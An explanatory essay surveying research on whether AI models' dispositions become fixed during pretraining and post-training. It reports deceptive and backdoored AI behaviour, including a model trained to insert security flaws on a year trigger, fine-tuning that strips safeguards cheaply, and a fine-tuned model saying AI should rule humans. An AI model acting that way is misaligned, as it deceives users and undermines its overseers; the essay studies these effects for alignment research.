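A disposition is a model's lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers teach most of the dispositions they care about in post-training, after the model has been trained on billions of pages about how people and machines behave. If something like a critical period closed during pretraining, post-training might only be able to cover up what the model had learned.

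A "fixed" disposition could be any of these:

- **One that survives later training.** To test this, researchers train the model on something else, or against the disposition, and measure it again.
- **One that returns easily after developers train it away.** The right comparison is with a model that never had it.
- **One that costs more to change than it cost to install.** Researchers can count the examples or tokens needed in each direction.

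A disposition might be fixed in the sense that it survives a lot of unrelated training, but still disappear after a hundred examples meant to remove it.

### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, some from fiction and some from safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's own behavior. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. To the training data for two of the models, they added machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either well or badly.

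The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. One asked whether the model would build a successor that followed its developers' goals or one that secretly kept its own. The extra documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
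|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The benefit of the good examples therefore lasted through post-training. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the harm from those examples did not last.

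This was a fairly easy test of survival, because little in post-training countered what the model had learned from the documents. The safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not about deception or power-seeking.

The experiment also gives little support to an early window. One model was trained on about a tenth as many of the good documents, all of them just before post-training. After post-training it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on them throughout. (Both figures are above 9 percent, probably because this comparison left out the prompt.) Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference of two points means little.

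### When to add safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and added safety data from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Before any safety data was added, the models were trained only on harmless text. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. For some models, the researchers also marked harmful text with a special tag.

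The best time to start adding the data depended on how the model generated its answers. With the usual method, starting after 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models, and never adding the data gave the least safe ones before post-training. A more cautious method generates several drafts and drops those that seem likely to lead to the harmful tag. It worked best when the model had seen the tag from the beginning.

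The team also fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems to test whether their safety would last. When answers were generated in the usual way, the safest models were now those whose training had included safety data from the 20 percent mark onward.

Models that began safety training earlier were also trained on more safety data, so timing and amount changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so timing must matter as well. That seems right, but it doesn't show a critical period that ends early, because a model trained on 360 billion tokens before its first example of a refusal could still become one of the safest.

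### Values set by example answers

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics throughout both stages. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

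Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on real conversations between people and a chatbot, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training. When the same model was trained on machine-written instructions, the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points instead. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration.

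The team reports that ordinary preference training caused "minimal to no" further change, but some of its results show larger changes. One method, SimPO, raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points, more than the 15-point rise the team attributed to fine-tuning.

The data seem to be the main reason some changes were small. In common preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore created 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points. When the team rewarded opposition instead, the model moved only partway, because it had rarely opposed immigration before.

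A third method, PPO, hardly changed the model's views in either direction. PPO rewards preferred answers but subtracts a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behavior. If training reached the best possible balance between the two, the result for a choice between two answers would be

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the extra reward for the preferred answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model opposes a policy 10 percent of the time and opposition earns 1 extra point. With β at 1, opposition rises only to 23 percent. With β at 0.2, it rises to 94 percent. The team did find larger changes with a weaker penalty, so a value that seems fixed may only reflect a number that an engineer chose.

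### Safety under unrelated training

Later training can make a model less safe even when that training is unrelated to safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data made them more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching safety and general reasoning together. For both harmful and ordinary requests, they had a model write out the goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences, then reason to an answer. They then trained the model on about 200 million tokens of this material.

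The table shows how often a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning:

| Training before fine-tuning | Half the examples about safety | No examples about safety |
|---|---|---|
| No added stage | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Documents from Tice and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Data from an earlier safety pretraining project | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Safety midtraining | 5.5% | 7.6% |

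Safety midtraining held up best. The result was similar with reinforcement learning, where replacing a mixture of safety and general tasks with general tasks alone lowered the original model's safety score by 13.2 points, but the midtrained model's by only 1.4. The documents from Tice and colleagues stopped helping without safety examples, though those documents were about deception and power, not refusing requests.

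The midtrained model wrote the reasoning in its own fine-tuning examples, which may have helped preserve its caution. Examples can pass on a model's dispositions even when their subject is unrelated. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on another model's answers to mathematics and commonsense questions picked up its political leanings. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the fine-tuning examples instead, the midtrained Qwen model still complied with fewer harmful requests, averaging 9.4 percent compared with 26.2 percent for the model without midtraining.

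Zhao and colleagues also report that their reasoning data worked much better in midtraining than in ordinary fine-tuning. Compliance was 7.5 percent after midtraining and 22.8 percent after fine-tuning. Both versions started training on the data from the same base model, so timing doesn't explain the difference. It must come from how the team trained them, perhaps from the learning rate or from which tokens counted toward the loss.

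Unwanted dispositions can also survive further training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior persisted through standard safety training, which did not include the 2024 trigger and so did little to change how the models responded to it.

### Preferences that come back

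The best evidence on whether a reversed disposition returns comes from Liu and colleagues. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on survey questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Some versions first learned to favor one party and then, in later stages, the other. Other versions were neutral at first. The team then fine-tuned every version against its current preference and counted how many answers flipped:

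| Preference after first stage, then after last | Flipped, two stages in all | Flipped, three stages in all |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, then Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Neutral, then Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic throughout | 26% | 28% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 35% | 62% |
| Neutral, then Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Republican throughout | 20% | 25% |

If an old preference returns easily, the models that reversed should flip more than those that began neutral. After three stages, they clearly did. After two stages, there was a small difference in one direction and none in the other. The results are averages over a limited number of versions of one model, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The three-stage results still resemble those of the Korean adoptees who relearned the sounds of a language they no longer understood.

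The models that were easiest to retrain, those that had gone from Republican to Democratic, looked very stable when tested only with prompts. When told to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, they changed only 2 to 6 percent of their answers, while models that had gone from neutral to Democratic changed 39 to 54 percent.

Jiaming Ji and colleagues describe a more general tendency for language models to revert to behavior learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Tice and colleagues note that this tendency seems to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If so, experiments on small models would underestimate it in larger ones.

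### A few examples against millions of tokens

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much it takes to override a disposition. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, whatever the price. They then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

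When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, favored the cheapest crew over the fair one. Those examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, so overriding the disposition took about 1/2,000 as much text as installing it. Opposing examples had less effect on a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers, which went from choosing the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time to 46 percent.

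Counting tokens exaggerates the contrast, because an example of the exact decision carries more information about it than a page describing the charter. The other examples also fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed which to follow. Still, real training data always contain some mistakes, and a disposition that gives way when 2 percent of the examples are wrong isn't fixed in any useful sense.

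The altered model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, but it had stopped acting on the charter's rules. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to check them.

Midtraining had some effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. Even when every example favored the charter, the midtrained model followed these rules only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without midtraining. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after one form of reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. They also say that the companies' published results conflict. OpenAI researchers found that the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear when models learned to reason, while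 Anthropic researchers found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning.

Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning can cheaply undo post-training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent this effect.

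How hard it is to change a disposition depends heavily on the training method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven models whose preferences ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions made any of them neutral. With DPO, the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. With some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture was enough.

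In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times and learns from differences in reward between the answers. Suppose the model gives the opposing answer 1 percent of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. The chance that all eight are the same is 0.99^8, or 92 percent, and then there is no difference to learn from. If the model gave the opposing answer 30 percent of the time, the chance would be only 6 percent. A strong preference can therefore be hard for GRPO to change.

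### Lock-in and "model raising"

In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, Amaral and Aschheim (2025) compare today's models to children who imitate everyone around them. They predict that more capable future models will pass through a phase in which goals and refusals become much harder to change, perhaps without anyone intending it. Beyond some point, they expect that reversing a refusal will require larger and larger changes and will damage the model's other abilities.

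That prediction is still conjecture, because their experiments didn't test it. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to act like a cautious scientist, and measured how much prompts could alter the rate of refusal:

stability = 1 − 2 × (average distance of each refusal rate from the mean)

If a model refuses 90 percent of the time under half the prompts and 10 percent under the other half, the mean is 0.5, the average distance is 0.4 and the stability is 0.2. In one model, stability rose from about 0.47 to 0.64 within 20 training steps, then drifted back toward its starting value by step 75, which is closer to the opposite of lock-in. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that never refuses. It measures resistance to prompts, which was a poor guide to resistance to training in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

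Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that it may be too late to achieve lasting alignment by the time post-training begins. They propose rewriting the whole pretraining corpus as the experience of a single first-person narrator, who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple lessons about honesty to hard moral dilemmas. They argue that values learned together with facts and skills would be harder to remove than values added later.

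Nobody has trained a model this way, so the proposal is also a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to teaching values and skills together, though they tested this after pretraining. The claim about timing looks weaker, because adding good examples late worked almost as well as spreading many more of them over all of pretraining, and refusals first introduced after 60 percent of training also worked well.

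### How far does the comparison with brains hold?

Engineers set a model's learning rate at every stage and can raise it again late in training, as Tice and colleagues did for midtraining, whereas a kitten cannot control how plastic its brain is.

Developers can also save a copy of a model and return to it if later training goes wrong, but they then lose whatever the model has learned since, and repeating pretraining is expensive. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Copying also allows an experiment that nobody could do with children. Researchers could give copies of one model the same 500 million tokens at different points in pretraining, holding the learning rate constant, and then count the examples needed to reverse the effect in each copy.

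No one seems to have found a model that develops brakes on plasticity during training, as a brain does when it matures. The nearest equivalents are penalties such as the one in PPO, which engineers add and can remove. Long training can make a network worse at learning new material, but that appears to be a side effect.

The evolutionary argument for critical periods doesn't apply to language models either, because they have no ancestors that reliably had a particular experience at a particular age. Developers choose their training data and its order.

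The parallels between animals and language models that hold up best come from how learning works rather than from a developmental schedule. Earlier learning has the most influence when later experience leaves a question open, as when the example crew assignments were consistent with both fairness and profit. A strong preference can limit the evidence a learner encounters, whether the learner is an imprinted chick or a model trained with GRPO. Behavior that seems to have disappeared can leave traces that make it easier to relearn, and these traces can be detected only through further training.
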